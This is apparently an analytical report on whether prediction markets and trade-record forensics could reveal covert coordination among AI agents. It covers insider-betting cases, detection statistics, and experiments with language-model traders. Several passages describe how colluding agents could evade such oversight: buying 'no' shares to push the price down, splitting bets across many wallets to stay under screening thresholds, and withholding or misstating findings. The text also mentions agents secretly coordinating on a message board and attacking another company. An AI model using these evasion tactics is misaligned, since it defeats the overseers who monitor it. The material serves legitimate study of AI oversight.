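The most revealing case of a single informed trader involves Operation Absolute Resolve, the raid in which US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. Prosecutors say that Gannon Van Dyke, the Army master sergeant they charged in April, helped plan the raid from about 8 December. He opened a Polymarket account around 26 December and bet only on contracts related to Venezuela, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*. According to the indictment, as reported in ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026), he staked $33,934 on 13 trades between 27 December and 2 January and made a profit of about $409,881.

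Most of the money went into one contract, on whether Maduro would be out by 31 January. The regulator's complaint alleges that he bought more than 436,000 "yes" shares for a profit of more than $404,000, according to a release reprinted by Mondo Visione, which would mean he paid an average of about 7 cents a share. He placed his final bet at 9:58 pm Eastern time on 2 January, when the price was still about 8 cents, according to Wealth Professional's *A trader’s US$410,000 Maduro bet win*.

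Public news had moved the odds much further. Newser's *Prediction Traders Rapidly Wagered on Maduro's Ouster* reports that a contract with the same deadline briefly touched 24.5% on 17 December, the day after President Trump ordered a blockade of sanctioned oil tankers. Anyone following the odds from then until the evening of the raid would have concluded that the danger to Maduro was passing. The price reached roughly 50% just before 2 am and about two-thirds shortly after. By 4:10 it had fallen back to 36.5%, and within ten minutes it jumped to 95.5%. The jump came at about the time of Trump's announcement, which Axios' *Someone made a huge profit predicting Maduro's capture. Here's what happened* (2026) puts at around 4:20. The earlier rise came more than two hours before the announcement but probably gave no warning of the raid, because people in Caracas may already have been reporting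 what they saw and heard.

Van Dyke could buy so many shares at a low price because many strangers were willing to bet against him. Traders would find it hard to make as much from a subsidised contract on AI coordination. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule, a trader who starts from a price of 7 cents can make at most 2.66 times the liquidity parameter b, so a sponsor would have to set b at about $152,000 for that trader to make $404,000. The strangers' willingness to sell also kept the price low, so noise trading can hide an informed trader's information while making it more profitable.

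Fortune (2026) reported that the account, then named Burdensome-Mix, had become the largest holder of "yes" shares well before news of the raid. This clue was visible in the public ledger but not in the price. Tyson Brody, a political researcher who looks for unusual trades, noticed it only after the capture. Two days later, nobody could say whether the trader had been lucky or informed, according to GBH (2026).

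Some traders look for these clues in advance. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) mentions AI bots built to spot possible insider trading and alert others. The group's later analysis, *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, found that professional traders and automated wallets appear to copy likely insiders on military contracts. They have good reason to, because more than half of the bets of at least $2,500 placed on those contracts at 35 cents or less had won. If the prices had been accurate, no more than about 35% should have.

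Fan and colleagues' results from the ledger are less encouraging. They tested whether recent purchases by new accounts, very large accounts or accounts with a record of good timing helped predict that an event would happen within one or three days. None of these signals improved on predictions that already used current prices. This and the earlier finding can both be true if informed bets come mostly in the final hours. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that in the last twelve hours before political markets closed, long-shot bets on the winning side outnumbered those on the losing side. Twelve hours might be enough to move a convoy, but it is very little time to investigate a group of AI agents. A colluding group that knew bots were copying large bets could also place a large bet on the wrong side so that the bots would push the price in that direction.

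Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and no court has yet decided whether he traded on what he knew. The charges against him include commodities fraud, wire fraud and the theft of nonpublic government information. The judge refused to dismiss the case, which ABC News describes as the first insider-trading trial over a prediction market. Jury selection began on 7 December 2026, and Fisher (2026), in *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet*, expected opening statements the next day. Van Dyke's lawyers maintain that the bets broke no laws and intend to argue that few people regarded such trading by soldiers as improper.

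The wire-fraud charge alone carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. A conviction would give other insiders a strong reason not to trade, while an acquittal might encourage them. Some of the contracts may disappear whatever the verdict. Fisher reports that on 4 December the Commodity Futures Trading Commission approved a rule against certain contracts on war and unlawful conduct. The rule might also affect a contract on whether AI agents had broken into another company's systems.

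### The cases nobody hears about

All four cases became known because somebody made a lot of money on an event that then happened, so they can't show how often insiders trade on a secret. Suppose a thousand organisations each have a secret, and insiders trade on 20 of them. Journalists who search for well-timed bets will find at most those 20 cases, and they would find the same ones if there were 50 secrets or 50,000. This kind of search also misses large bets on events that never happened, which makes suspicious trades look more reliable than they are. It misses insiders who bet too little to stand out as well, so informed trading may be more common than the known cases suggest.

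According to *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, 87.5% of documented insider cases involve contracts on whether something will happen by a given date. Insiders may prefer such contracts, or their bets may be easiest to recognise when a sudden event settles the contract. Coordination that continues quietly for months would produce no such event.

A fairer test is to start with the events and look at prices beforehand. Fan and colleagues searched 3,686 Polymarket contracts on geopolitical conflicts for unscheduled events that happened, such as strikes, ceasefires and meetings, and found 208 that they could date by the first report on the web. For each event, they followed the most heavily traded contract that it settled as "yes". They counted the event as predicted if this contract cost at least 50 cents.

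Prices had predicted 43% of the events a week before the first report, 56% a day before (109 of the 193 events with a contract trading), 64% six hours before and 78% one minute before. The late rise may partly reflect earlier reports that the researchers missed. By comparison, prices a day ahead correctly predicted all 51 central-bank decisions in the study, which had publicly known dates.

Prices differed widely between the kinds of events in these averages. A day ahead, the median price was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, 76 cents for sanctions and diplomatic measures, and 32 cents for both military strikes and ceasefires. Secrecy may explain the gap between talks and strikes, since people planning a summit often have reason to let it be known, while people planning an air strike try hard to hide it. Other explanations are possible, but the gap was still 37 cents after Fan and colleagues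 allowed for the contract's age, deadline and trading volume. They found no sign that heavier trading brought earlier warning. That should discourage a sponsor who hopes to buy early warning with a larger subsidy, although the estimate is imprecise and none of these contracts tested a subsidy.

Prices predicted timing especially poorly. Fan and colleagues compared each deadline ladder with a forecast based on how likely the event was, with no information about its date. They estimated that only about an eighth of the information in prices was about the date. Almost all of that came on days when traders already thought the event at least 50% likely. When the event still looked unlikely, prices predicted its date worse than a forecast that spread the chance evenly over the remaining days. Most traders would probably consider coordination among AI agents unlikely early on.

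Prices can also mislead an overseer by rising when no event is coming. Fan and colleagues tested whether a whole ladder of contracts could warn that an event would happen within seven days. With the threshold set low enough to catch half of the events, 26.5% of the ladder's warnings were right, compared with 21.1% for a single contract. The better method therefore still gave about three false alarms for every true one. That may be acceptable if the response to each alarm is an afternoon of reading logs, but not if it is shutting down a company's agents.

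This list overstates how well the market anticipates secrets, because it contains only events that Polymarket had listed and reporters eventually described. For 76 of the 208 events, the main contract had opened less than a week before. If a ring of AI agents is never discovered, there is no later report to check the price against. Traders could anticipate far fewer than 56% of such secrets, and we can't determine the share from trading records.

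### What laboratory markets add

Experimenters can avoid this problem because they create the secrets themselves. They give each trader some private information, know the true answer, and record the failures along with the successes. Galanis reports that in Page and Siemroth's 664 markets with human traders, prices reflected nearly all of the public information but less than half of the private information.

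As a rough illustration, suppose public information puts a contract at 10 cents and everything the traders privately know would put it at 90. If the price reflected less than half of that difference, it would be below 50 cents. An overseer would see that something had changed but badly underestimate it. The Maduro odds fit this pattern because they responded more to a public blockade than to a man who allegedly knew about the raid. The laboratory traders also had no careers to lose and nobody to protect, so markets in real secrets may well do worse.

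Galanis ran his own experiment with language models in place of the people. He formed twelve teams of three from eight models. In eight of the teams, all three agents were copies of the same model. Each agent started with £1,000 and traded one, two or three times. Across all 1,772 markets, the median price of the right answer was 91 cents, although in the hardest setting it was 50 cents.

The median market was good, but many others were badly wrong. The mean squared error over all 1,772 markets was 0.266, while a price that never left 50 cents would have scored 0.25. On this measure, an overseer would have done slightly better to ignore the markets and assume even odds. She would see only one price, and couldn't tell from it whether her market was typical or one of the failures.

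In the hardest setting, pricing a contract can take a lot of reasoning. Suppose three auditors are betting on the logs of three companies, and each has seen the logs of a different pair. A contract pays $1 if agents at exactly two of the companies posted hidden messages. Agents at all three did, so the contract is worth nothing.

The first auditor has seen posts at B and C. The contract will pay only if A has none, so she sets the price at 50 cents. If she had found none at either company, she would have set it at zero, so everyone can infer that B or C has posts. The second auditor has seen posts at A and C, and leaves the price at 50 cents. If C had none, he would have known that B had some, and he would have moved the price to $1 or to zero. Since he didn't move it, the third auditor can infer that C has posts. She has seen posts at A and B, so she knows that all three companies have them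 and sells until the price is near zero.

Galanis's agents rarely got that far, although the problem is a version of a well-known puzzle that they could describe when he asked about it separately. People find it hard too, and in the experiments he cites, most subjects manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know.

In half of the experimental conditions, the agents could have solved the problem by posting what they had seen, but the public comments didn't help. Each agent also wrote a private justification that only it could read later. These private notes averaged 83.5 words, compared with 40 for the public comments, and were longer on average in 99% of the markets. Galanis calls this information hoarding. Length alone is weak evidence of hoarding, because anyone may write more when explaining a decision privately than when announcing it.

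He therefore had another model judge whether each comment revealed the agent's finding, withheld it or stated the opposite. Markets could last three, six or nine rounds. The agents were most guarded in the first round and more open in rounds three, six and nine, and they opened up in rounds three and six even when they knew that the market would last nine. Yet the first two agents in the trading order were hardly more open on their final turns, when honesty could no longer hurt them.

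This only partly supports the sceptics, who expect informed traders to hold back because waiting is profitable. These agents did hold back, but apparently without working out when it was profitable. Agents that plan better might profit more from delaying and reveal less. In a further 1,728 markets, Galanis told the agents what the earlier markets had shown, including that comments hadn't improved accuracy. Prices became no more accurate, and the agents withheld more information and lied more.

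More capable models might do better. The table compares the four most capable January teams with the four teams of newer models that Galanis tested in April 2026, by the share of markets that ended within 10 cents of the true value.

| The contract pays if | January | April |
|---|---|---|
| At least two findings are positive | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| All three are positive (one is not) | 86.8% | 100% |
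| All three are positive (they are) | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Exactly two are positive, and each agent sees only the others' findings | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The mean squared error in April was 0.149, clearly better than even odds. In the hardest setting, though, two-thirds of the markets ended near 50 cents. Among all the January teams, 30.3% of markets in that setting had ended within 10 cents of the wrong answer, compared with 10.4% in April. This is an improvement for an overseer, because a price of 50 cents at least doesn't point her toward the wrong answer. Models released since April may be able to follow the whole chain of reasoning.

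The agents in all of these markets had an easier task than an informant inside a colluding group would have. Galanis gave them accurate findings, told them how those findings determined the payout, and asked them to make money. None of them stood to lose anything outside the market if the price became accurate.

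## How informed trading is picked out of the records

The bets on Maduro's capture were easier to see in the public ledger than in the price, so an overseer who studied individual trades might notice a secret that the price doesn't show. But she would need to tell an informed buyer from a lucky one or a good forecaster, ideally before the contract settles. Economists have worked on this problem in stock markets for decades, and in 2026 several research groups developed methods for prediction markets.

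### Methods from the stock market

An event study starts from a public announcement and works backwards. An analyst estimates how a company's shares normally move with the market, subtracts those expected returns from the actual returns in the days before the announcement, and adds up the differences. If the unexplained gain is 5% in the two weeks before a takeover bid and 20% on the day of the bid, roughly a fifth of the total came early. Insiders may have been buying, but a newspaper rumour or good guesses could also have raised the price, and prices alone can't show who the buyers were.

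Another method uses orders instead of prices and needs no announcement. Easley and colleagues proposed it in 1996 and called it the probability of informed trading, or PIN. They assumed that private news arrives on some days and not on others. Let a be the chance that it arrives on a given day, m the average number of orders that informed traders place when it does, and e the average number that uninformed traders place each day on each side of the market. On an average day informed traders then place am orders out of a total of am + 2e, so

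PIN = am / (am + 2e).

With a = 0.2, m = 50 and e = 45, informed traders place 10 of every 100 orders, so PIN is 0.10. QuestDB, a database company, gives a version of the formula with separate rates for uninformed buying and selling.

An analyst can't observe a, m or e directly, so they count the buy and sell orders each day and find the values that make those counts most likely. In this example, a day without private news has about 45 orders of each kind, while a day with good private news has about 95 buy orders and 45 sell orders. A run of lopsided days therefore raises the estimate of PIN, even if a popular social media post caused them. PIN is also an average over many days, so it suits a company with regular private news better than a contract about one secret. If private news arrives on only one day in 250, PIN falls to about 0.2%, although informed traders still place 50 of the 140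 orders on that day.

Researchers can rarely check such measures, because they seldom know which trades were informed. Ahern (2020), in *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?*, used legal documents from insider-trading cases, which record when people received information and when they traded on it. He collected 410 episodes at 312 companies from cases US authorities filed between 2009 and 2013. When the information was short-lived, the imbalance between buy and sell orders reliably predicted insider trading, and so did the effective spread, which measures how far trade prices are from the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers. When the information stayed valuable for longer, none of the standard measures he considered was reliable. Insiders who could wait traded on days when the market was liquid and their orders were harder to notice.

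PIN itself has failed in a similar way. *Do prices reveal the presence of informed trading?* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2012) studied investors who were building up large stakes in companies and later had to disclose them to the US regulator. These investors had valuable private information while they were buying, but PIN and several other measures indicated a lower level of informed trading at those times.

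These results are discouraging because knowledge of a group of colluding AI agents could stay valuable for months. An employee who knew about the group, or the agents themselves, could wait for a busy day to trade. Ahern's sample may also make the measures look better than they are, because it contains only insiders whom the authorities caught. Some of those cases began with automated surveillance by FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulatory body, and a measure would predict them well if the surveillance relied on something similar. Ahern allowed for this by separating them from cases that began with tips and other ordinary detective work, but this does not correct for the absence of insiders who were never caught.

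### Lopsided trading on Kalshi

VPIN, a successor to PIN, can be calculated while a contract is still trading. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, adapted it to Kalshi, using 41.6 million trades. They compared single-name contracts, which concern one person or company, with broad contracts on subjects such as inflation, share indices and the price of bitcoin. Somebody may know for certain whether Jeff Bezos will attend the Super Bowl, but nobody knows where the S&P 500 will close tomorrow. As they expected, trades moved prices more in the single-name contracts, and almost all of the effect was permanent, which suggests that the trades carried information.

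To calculate VPIN, Bartlett and O'Hara divided the trading in each contract into successive blocks of $500. They considered only the side that accepted a standing offer, which Kalshi's records identify. For each block they calculated

imbalance = |dollars spent on yes − dollars spent on no| / 500.

A block with $400 on "yes" and $100 on "no" has an imbalance of 0.6. VPIN is the average imbalance over the last 20 blocks. The researchers tested whether VPIN predicted what market makers would gain or lose in the next block. They restricted the test to prices between 30 and 70 cents because, once an outcome becomes clear, almost everyone buys the winning side, with or without private information.

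In single-name contracts, market makers earned an average of $41 a block when VPIN was in its lowest fifth and lost an average of $12 when it was in its highest fifth. In that highest fifth, contracts settled "yes" 35.9% of the time if traders had mostly been buying "yes" and 22.0% if they had mostly been buying "no". VPIN predicted nothing in broad contracts, probably because one-sided trading there follows recent price moves, which can easily reverse.

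A contract on one AI developer's agents would be a single-name contract, the type for which VPIN works best. But it would probably trade well below 30 cents, outside the range that Bartlett and O'Hara tested, and a first reading requires $10,000 of trading. The signal is also weak. Even after heavy "yes" buying, nearly two-thirds of the contracts settled "no". And because VPIN ignores direction, agents who bought "no" shares to hide their coordination would raise it just as much as an employee who bought "yes" shares to profit from exposing them. An overseer would have to look at the trades to see which side was active, and Kalshi's published trades don't identify the traders.

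Bartlett and O'Hara also found that market makers stay in contracts where informed traders are most common because other traders there pay too much for "yes" shares. Contracts priced in the forties settled "yes" only 37% of the time, and the typical single-name contract traded 4.5 cents above the rate at which such contracts paid out. Market makers earn more from this optimism than they lose to informed traders. If a contract on AI coordination attracted similar optimists, an informant would have people to trade with, contrary to the earlier worry that noise traders would be scarce. The overseer would then have to discount the price a little before treating it as a probability.

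### Five features of a suspicious bet

Polymarket's ledger lets researchers follow each wallet across contracts. Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 contracts traded between February 2024 and February 2026. They scored each combination of a wallet and a contract separately, since someone with inside knowledge of one event may know nothing special about others. A bet scored higher if it was large compared with other people's bets and with the wallet's own history, mostly on one side of the contract, profitable, and placed shortly before the outcome.

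The screen flagged 210,718 combinations. These bets won 69.9% of the time, and Mitts and Ofir estimate that they brought in about $143 million in anomalous profit. They found that the win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above what chance would produce. Profitability is one of the screen's five features, so the screen favours winning bets, which makes the comparison with chance less conclusive.

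The averages also suggest that the list contains many people who were not insiders in the ordinary sense. The average profit is about $680 per flagged combination. The study covered fewer than 50,000 wallets, which means there were more than four flagged combinations per wallet. People who happened to learn one secret would not produce that pattern, but habitual traders with good judgement might. In Columbia Law School's interview *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts says he would also classify as informed the traders who built detailed county-by-county models of the 2024 presidential election. That definition is reasonable for an economist, but an overseer looking for leaks from an AI company would want to exclude such traders.

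Mitts and Ofir consider $143 million "almost certainly a lower bound" because they counted only purchases, ignored positions below $500, and could not detect insiders who deliberately kept their bets small. But they acknowledge that other errors could make the figure too high. A profitable bet may have been one half of a hedge whose other half lost money elsewhere, and some of the patterns may be coincidences. Mitts says in the interview that most informed trading is very difficult, if not impossible, to detect, and that the soldier accused over the Maduro bets was an exception because he had used a personal email address.

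The screen can't warn anyone in advance. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) points out that two of the screen's features, profitability and closeness to the outcome, become known only when the outcome does. Without them, the screen would flag large, one-sided bets by people who don't usually make them, and many honest enthusiasts fit that description.

### Skilled traders and one-time insiders

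Gómez-Cram and colleagues tried to separate skill from luck, using every Polymarket trade from 2023 to 2025. For each account, they kept the events, sizes, prices and times of its trades, but chose at random whether it had bought or sold. They kept or reversed all of an account's trades on one event together, because a trader who buys "Trump wins" and sells "Harris wins" is making the same bet twice. Repeating this 10,000 times gave a range of profits the account could have made by guessing. They classed the account as skilled if its real profit was in the top 5% of that range. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, also by Nechepurenko, explains the method in detail.

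According to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, 54,477 accounts, or 3.14%, passed the test. Another 29% made money but not enough to rule out luck. A 5% threshold lets through about one in twenty accounts that guess at random, provided they bet on enough events, so the researchers repeated the test on events they had set aside. Of the accounts that passed the first time, 44% passed again. Luck alone would have produced closer to 5%, and a similar test of mutual fund managers produced about 10%.

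Total profit was a poor guide to skill. The Jerusalem Post reports that only 12% of the biggest winners beat the random benchmark, and that about 60% of the "lucky winners" lost money on the other set of events.

The test measures whether an account keeps choosing the right side, not why, so a trader who understands basketball statistics and one who reads classified cables could get the same result. The test also can't identify an insider who trades on one secret and stops. If she bet on a single event, randomly reversing her trades can produce only her real profit or an equal loss. About half of the 10,000 repetitions therefore match her profit, however large it was, and she looks no more skilled than someone who guessed one coin toss. She would have to win on at least five events to reach the top 5%, since the chance of guessing five in a row is one in 32. Gómez-Cram and colleagues in any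 case required at least ten events.

A second method looks for one-time insiders by flagging accounts that were new when they traded, concentrated on one event, bet and won large amounts, and went quiet once the contract settled. The account behind the Maduro bets fit this pattern exactly, as Sethi describes in *Guessing Games*. The method flagged 1,950 accounts. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* reports that three of them had traded on the Venezuelan operation, and that the leading account's profit matches the figure in the indictment to the dollar. Stephanie reports in *Polymarket's "smart money" is just 3% of users, study finds* that suspected insiders moved prices faster than skilled traders did, but only around isolated events.

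One match with an indictment is some evidence that the method works, but nobody has published the share of the 1,950 flagged accounts that belonged to insiders. The study covered 1.72 million accounts, so if the method flagged just one innocent account in every thousand, it would have produced about 1,720 false names, which is most of the list. Many innocent newcomers also open an account because one event interests them, win, and never return. The large sums required for flagging exclude most of them, but an investigator could still treat a name on the list only as a reason to ask questions.

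### How much of the price movement came early

Nechepurenko's Information Leakage Score applies the idea of an event study to a single contract. It gives the share of the price's total movement that took place before the public heard the news:

score = (price at the news − opening price) / (final price − opening price).

Suppose a contract opens at 10 cents, trades at 46 cents when the news breaks, and then settles "yes" at $1. The price rose 36 cents before the news, out of a total rise of 90 cents, so the score is 0.40. If the price had still been 10 cents when the news broke, the score would have been zero. A negative score means the price moved the wrong way before the news.

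A high score doesn't prove a leak, because good public forecasting also moves the price early. The score also doesn't identify the buyers. *ForesightFlow* restricts the score to contracts that open between 10 and 90 cents and eventually move by at least 5 cents, and discards results that change much when the assumed time of the news shifts slightly. In a pilot study of 725 contracts, scores based on a rough estimate of the news time did not distinguish contracts on sudden events from a matched comparison group.

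The formula needs changing for contracts with a deadline, which include most documented insider cases. Their prices tend to fall as the deadline approaches and nothing happens. Suppose a contract on whether an AI developer will confirm covert coordination within a year opens at 40 cents, and traders think confirmation is equally likely in any month that begins without one. After 11 months of silence the fair price is about 4 cents. If somebody then buys on inside knowledge and lifts it to 10 cents just before the confirmation, the score is

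(0.10 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = −0.50.

This suggests that the market was badly misled, when in fact an informed buyer had more than doubled the price. A corrected version compares the price with the 4 cents that traders should have expected by then:

(0.10 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.10.

The Iran contract described earlier shows the same problem. Its price fell from 60 cents on 30 January to 17 cents shortly before the news, which gives an uncorrected score of about −1.1, even though six new wallets were apparently buying on inside knowledge.

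In *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, Nechepurenko applied the deadline version to 12,708 contracts on military, regulatory and corporate events. He could calculate a score for only 88 of them, and only 12 of those scores held up when he moved the assumed time of the event. Even with the correction, none of the three groups of recent contracts had a positive median score. In one group, formal regulatory decisions, the correction raised the median from −0.21 to −0.02, which suggests that the apparent error there was mostly the normal effect of passing time.

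The score did even worse on suspected cases. Of 32 contracts linked to publicly documented suspicions of insider trading, it applied to only one, on whether US regulators would approve a bitcoin fund, and that contract scored 0.012. The most common obstacle was vague wording. Fourteen contracts depended on terms such as "strike" or "custody" that left it unclear what would count and when it had happened. When Nechepurenko had the dates of 50 events checked independently, the two sets of dates matched to the day only 57.8% of the time. For regulatory decisions with several formal stages, agreement fell to 35.7%.

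Covert coordination would be at least as hard to date. OpenAI's agents began using the shared board in May and attacked Hugging Face in July, and the company described the board publicly in August. An analyst who dated the event to July or August would count a June price rise as a leak, but one who dated it to May would count the same rise as a reaction.

### Long shots that win too often

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective asked whether improbable bets win more often than they should. It defined a long-shot bet as a single wallet spending at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. Its April 2026 report covers all contracts settled on Polymarket since January 2021 and includes 66,425 such bets.

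| Long-shot bets | Share that won |
|---|---|
| All contracts | 14% |
| All political contracts | 25% |
| Elections | 23.5% |
| What a politician will say | 23.6% |
| Military and defence | 51.8% |

Only the military contracts exceed the 35% limit that accurate prices would imply, and they do so by a wide margin. Elections are a useful comparison because nobody can know in advance how millions of people will vote, whereas planners and soldiers know about a coming air strike.

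The high success rate could still have an innocent explanation. Long-shot bets on Donald Trump did well in 2024 because the market had underestimated him, and traders may have underestimated the risk of war in the same way. Many of the bets also depend on the same events. Before the US strike on Iran in June 2025, wallets placed 19 long-shot bets on three contracts that all settled "yes" because of the strike, so those 19 wins are closer to one correct prediction than to 19. If a few wars account for most of the winning bets, the 51.8% is much less precise than it would be if the thousands of bets in the study were independent.

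The Collective therefore checked whether the wins were concentrated in a few wallets, which would suggest insiders. In contracts decided by the public, such as elections, 11% of wallets that placed long-shot bets had won at least 90% of them. In contracts decided by a group such as an army or a cabinet, the figure was 18%. Records this good can arise without insiders, since a wallet that wins its only long-shot bet has a perfect record. The 11% serves as a baseline for such luck, and the figure for group decisions is only seven percentage points higher.

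In August the Anti-Corruption Data Collective narrowed its search to wallets that bet on very few subjects and win more than 75% of their long shots, which *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* calls Orcas. It found 152 of them in military contracts, with total winnings of more than $8 million. Their average return was 132%, while large professional traders and bots lost 1% or 2% on their long-shot bets. High returns are expected, since the Orcas were chosen for winning. It is more telling that over half of them placed their first long-shot bet within two days of opening an account, because the definition didn't require that.

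The investigators then followed the money in and out of these wallets. The trail often ended at a company that pools the funds of thousands of customers, and only a subpoena could reveal which customer was involved. The Collective warns that such inquiries can take months. A police force or regulator might accept that delay after a crime, but it would be a serious problem for an overseer trying to stop a group of agents that was still active.

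### The largest winners

The richest accounts on Polymarket are probably the wrong place to start looking for insiders. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) examined 588 million trades worth $67 billion. They found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits, but that insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners' profits. Successful traders tended to post standing offers and wait for others to accept them, while unsuccessful ones accepted whatever offers were available. The market makers Bartlett and O'Hara studied on Kalshi made their money in much the same way.

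This doesn't contradict the evidence of insider trading in military contracts. A sergeant who makes a few hundred thousand dollars from one secret may still not be among the platform's largest winners. Even the $143 million that Mitts and Ofir estimate is only about 0.2% of the trading in Akey and colleagues' data. The two studies count different trades, so the comparison is rough, but insiders could be common and still account for little of the money traded.

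The researchers disagree more directly about skill. Gómez-Cram and colleagues see strong evidence of lasting ability in the 44% of accounts that passed twice. Akey and colleagues found that accounts' monthly results persisted only modestly, and they think even this persistence may reflect which accounts remain in the sample. For example, if unlucky traders give up, those still trading a few months later will look better than average. The disagreement matters to an overseer who plans to watch the trades of a few accounts with good records, because some of those accounts may not keep doing well.

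### When nobody exposes the coordination

Most of these methods would miss the kind of informant the optimists describe. In the first example, an employee who had seen troubling logs spent $405 to raise the price of a contract from 10 cents to 40. Mitts and Ofir's screen excludes her because she spent less than $500. Her spending is also far below the $2,500 that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective requires. The skill test requires bets on ten events, and she has bet on only one. Her purchase is also too small to fill one $500 block in Bartlett and O'Hara's calculation.

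The leakage score would register her trade only if the coordination later became public. If the price was still 40 cents when the developer confirmed the coordination, the score would be 0.30/0.90, or 0.33. If the colluding agents had bought "no" shares and pushed the price back to 10 cents, the score would be zero.

A sponsor could make her easier to find by paying for a larger market. With b = $100,000 she would spend about $40,500, enough to meet every size threshold. But if nobody exposed the coordination before the deadline, the contract would settle "no" and she would lose her money, even though she was right about the agents. Mitts and Ofir's screen favours profitable bets, and the methods that look for Orcas or for new accounts with large winnings can only find traders who won, so she would look like any other losing trader in the records.

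The colluding agents would be among the winners in that case, but they wouldn't look like insiders either. In the earlier example, they bought "no" shares while the "yes" price fell from 30 cents to 5, so they paid between 70 and 95 cents a share for a modest return on bets that weren't long shots. The screen might flag the bets as large and all on one side, but they wouldn't precede any event. Winning "no" bets are also very common, with more than 73% of contracts settling "no" according to data cited by the Jerusalem Post.

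Researchers can't easily design a better detector for this purpose because they have almost nothing to test it on. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* cites a calculation that about 14 confirmed cases are needed to show that a detector which catches 70% of informed trading is better than one with no skill. OpenAI's message board would supply at most one case, and only if people had been trading a contract on it at the time. An overseer would have to use a detector developed on air strikes and product launches, which, unlike quiet coordination, have a public date.

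The records are more useful once coordination has been discovered some other way. Polymarket's ledger keeps every trade, so an investigator could look for wallets that bought "yes" shares before the announcement. In the case of the message board, purchases between late May and early August might have led her to people who had understood the warning signs and could explain why nobody acted. She would also have a known date to count back from, as most of these methods were designed to require.

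Even then, software can easily stay below the thresholds. An agent with $40,500 to spend could divide it among 100 wallets at no extra cost. Each $405 purchase would be too small for Mitts and Ofir's screen, and an investigator would first have to establish that the wallets were acting together.

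## Whether coordinated AI traders can be told from traders that think alike

A hundred wallets that buy the same contract within an hour may belong to a ring or to a hundred strangers who asked the same AI model what to buy. The two groups can leave nearly identical trading records. An investigator therefore needs evidence that would be unlikely if the traders were strangers using the same model.

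### Why unconnected AI traders buy together

Language models share many of their mistakes, so they also tend to make the same trades. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran markets under the logarithmic market scoring rule with AI agents as traders. The correlation between two agents' errors was 0.70, where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they always err together.

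If every pair among N forecasters has an error correlation of ρ, their average forecast is about as good as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With ρ = 0.70, ten agents are worth 1.4 independent ones, and so are forty. Begin and colleagues found that the number stayed flat as they went from 5 agents to 40. The ten-agent market was right 67.6% of the time, less often than a single agent working alone (70.2%). Mixing different models lowered the correlation from 0.68 to 0.40, which by the same formula would make ten agents worth about 2.2.

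Even models from different developers behave alike. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.69 between a DeepSeek model and a Llama model on prediction-market questions. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), models that were questioned separately and could not communicate still gave the same trading signals. The paper cites a comparison of more than 300 models in which the larger and more accurate ones had the most similar errors, so the resemblance may grow as models improve. It also cites evidence that stock trading in companies that are hard to assess became more one-sided after ChatGPT's public launch, as it would if many investors relied on the same few models.

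Ren and colleagues describe Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents followed the crowd less than people did. This is compatible with the other findings, because agents that each interpret the same news for themselves can act alike without following anyone.

Copying also makes accounts that run different software trade alike. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that large accounts and bots on Polymarket appear to follow suspected insiders. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) reports that a wallet that has made money is not necessarily profitable to copy. A group of accounts that buys together and loses money may therefore just be copying a poorly chosen wallet.

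Suppose the members of a ring place matching orders within a minute 90% of the time, while unconnected copies of one model do so 60% of the time. One such episode multiplies the odds that a group is a ring by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so an investigator's initial odds of 1 to 1,000 would become 1.5 to 1,000. Further episodes help only if each gives unconnected copies a new chance to trade differently, so several episodes explained by the same piece of news add little.

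### What strangers would be unlikely to do

Shared funding is much less likely to be a coincidence. If one wallet sends money to fifty others and all fifty are used to buy the same contract, they probably have one owner. But that owner may have told the agents using them what to buy, in which case the coordination isn't covert in the sense used here. Agents that belong to different people and coordinate without their owners' knowledge would normally have separate funds.

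Frequent trades between the same accounts are also suspicious, because traders on an exchange generally don't choose whom they trade with.

An account's reactions can also suggest that it has a partner. Suppose account B sells whenever account A buys 500 shares, but does nothing when a stranger places an identical order. Copies of one model that respond only to prices and news would treat the two orders alike. But a bot that copies particular wallets would also treat them differently, so the investigator should check whether A responds to B as well.

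Joint restraint is the sign most closely tied to collusion for profit. In the earlier example, five colluding agents made $45 each, although any one of them could have made $81 by cheating. If an agent gives up that extra $36 on contract after contract, but only when the same four others are trading, its behavior is hard to explain without some understanding among the five. The presence of the same four matters because a program may also trade too cautiously by mistake, as the Q-learners of Dou and colleagues did.

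### The network of trades on Polymarket

The largest test on real trading records is *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a Columbia University study that first appeared in November 2025. It analysed 67.7 million Polymarket trades made between November 2022 and October 2025, looking for accounts that trade mainly with one another. Wash trading means trading with one's own accounts or with accomplices to make a market look busier than it is. Some Polymarket users had a reason to do this because they expected the company to reward active traders with a new cryptocurrency.

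Their method gives each wallet a starting score between 0 and 1. The score is the share of the wallet's trading that took place in contracts where it closed out a position, getting rid of at least 99.5% of its holding. Wash traders do this to reuse their money, but so do honest market makers. The method therefore also considers whom the wallet trades with:

new score = ½ × starting score + ½ × average score of its trading partners.

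The average gives more weight to partners the wallet trades with more. The researchers repeated this step until the scores stopped changing, which took 12 rounds.

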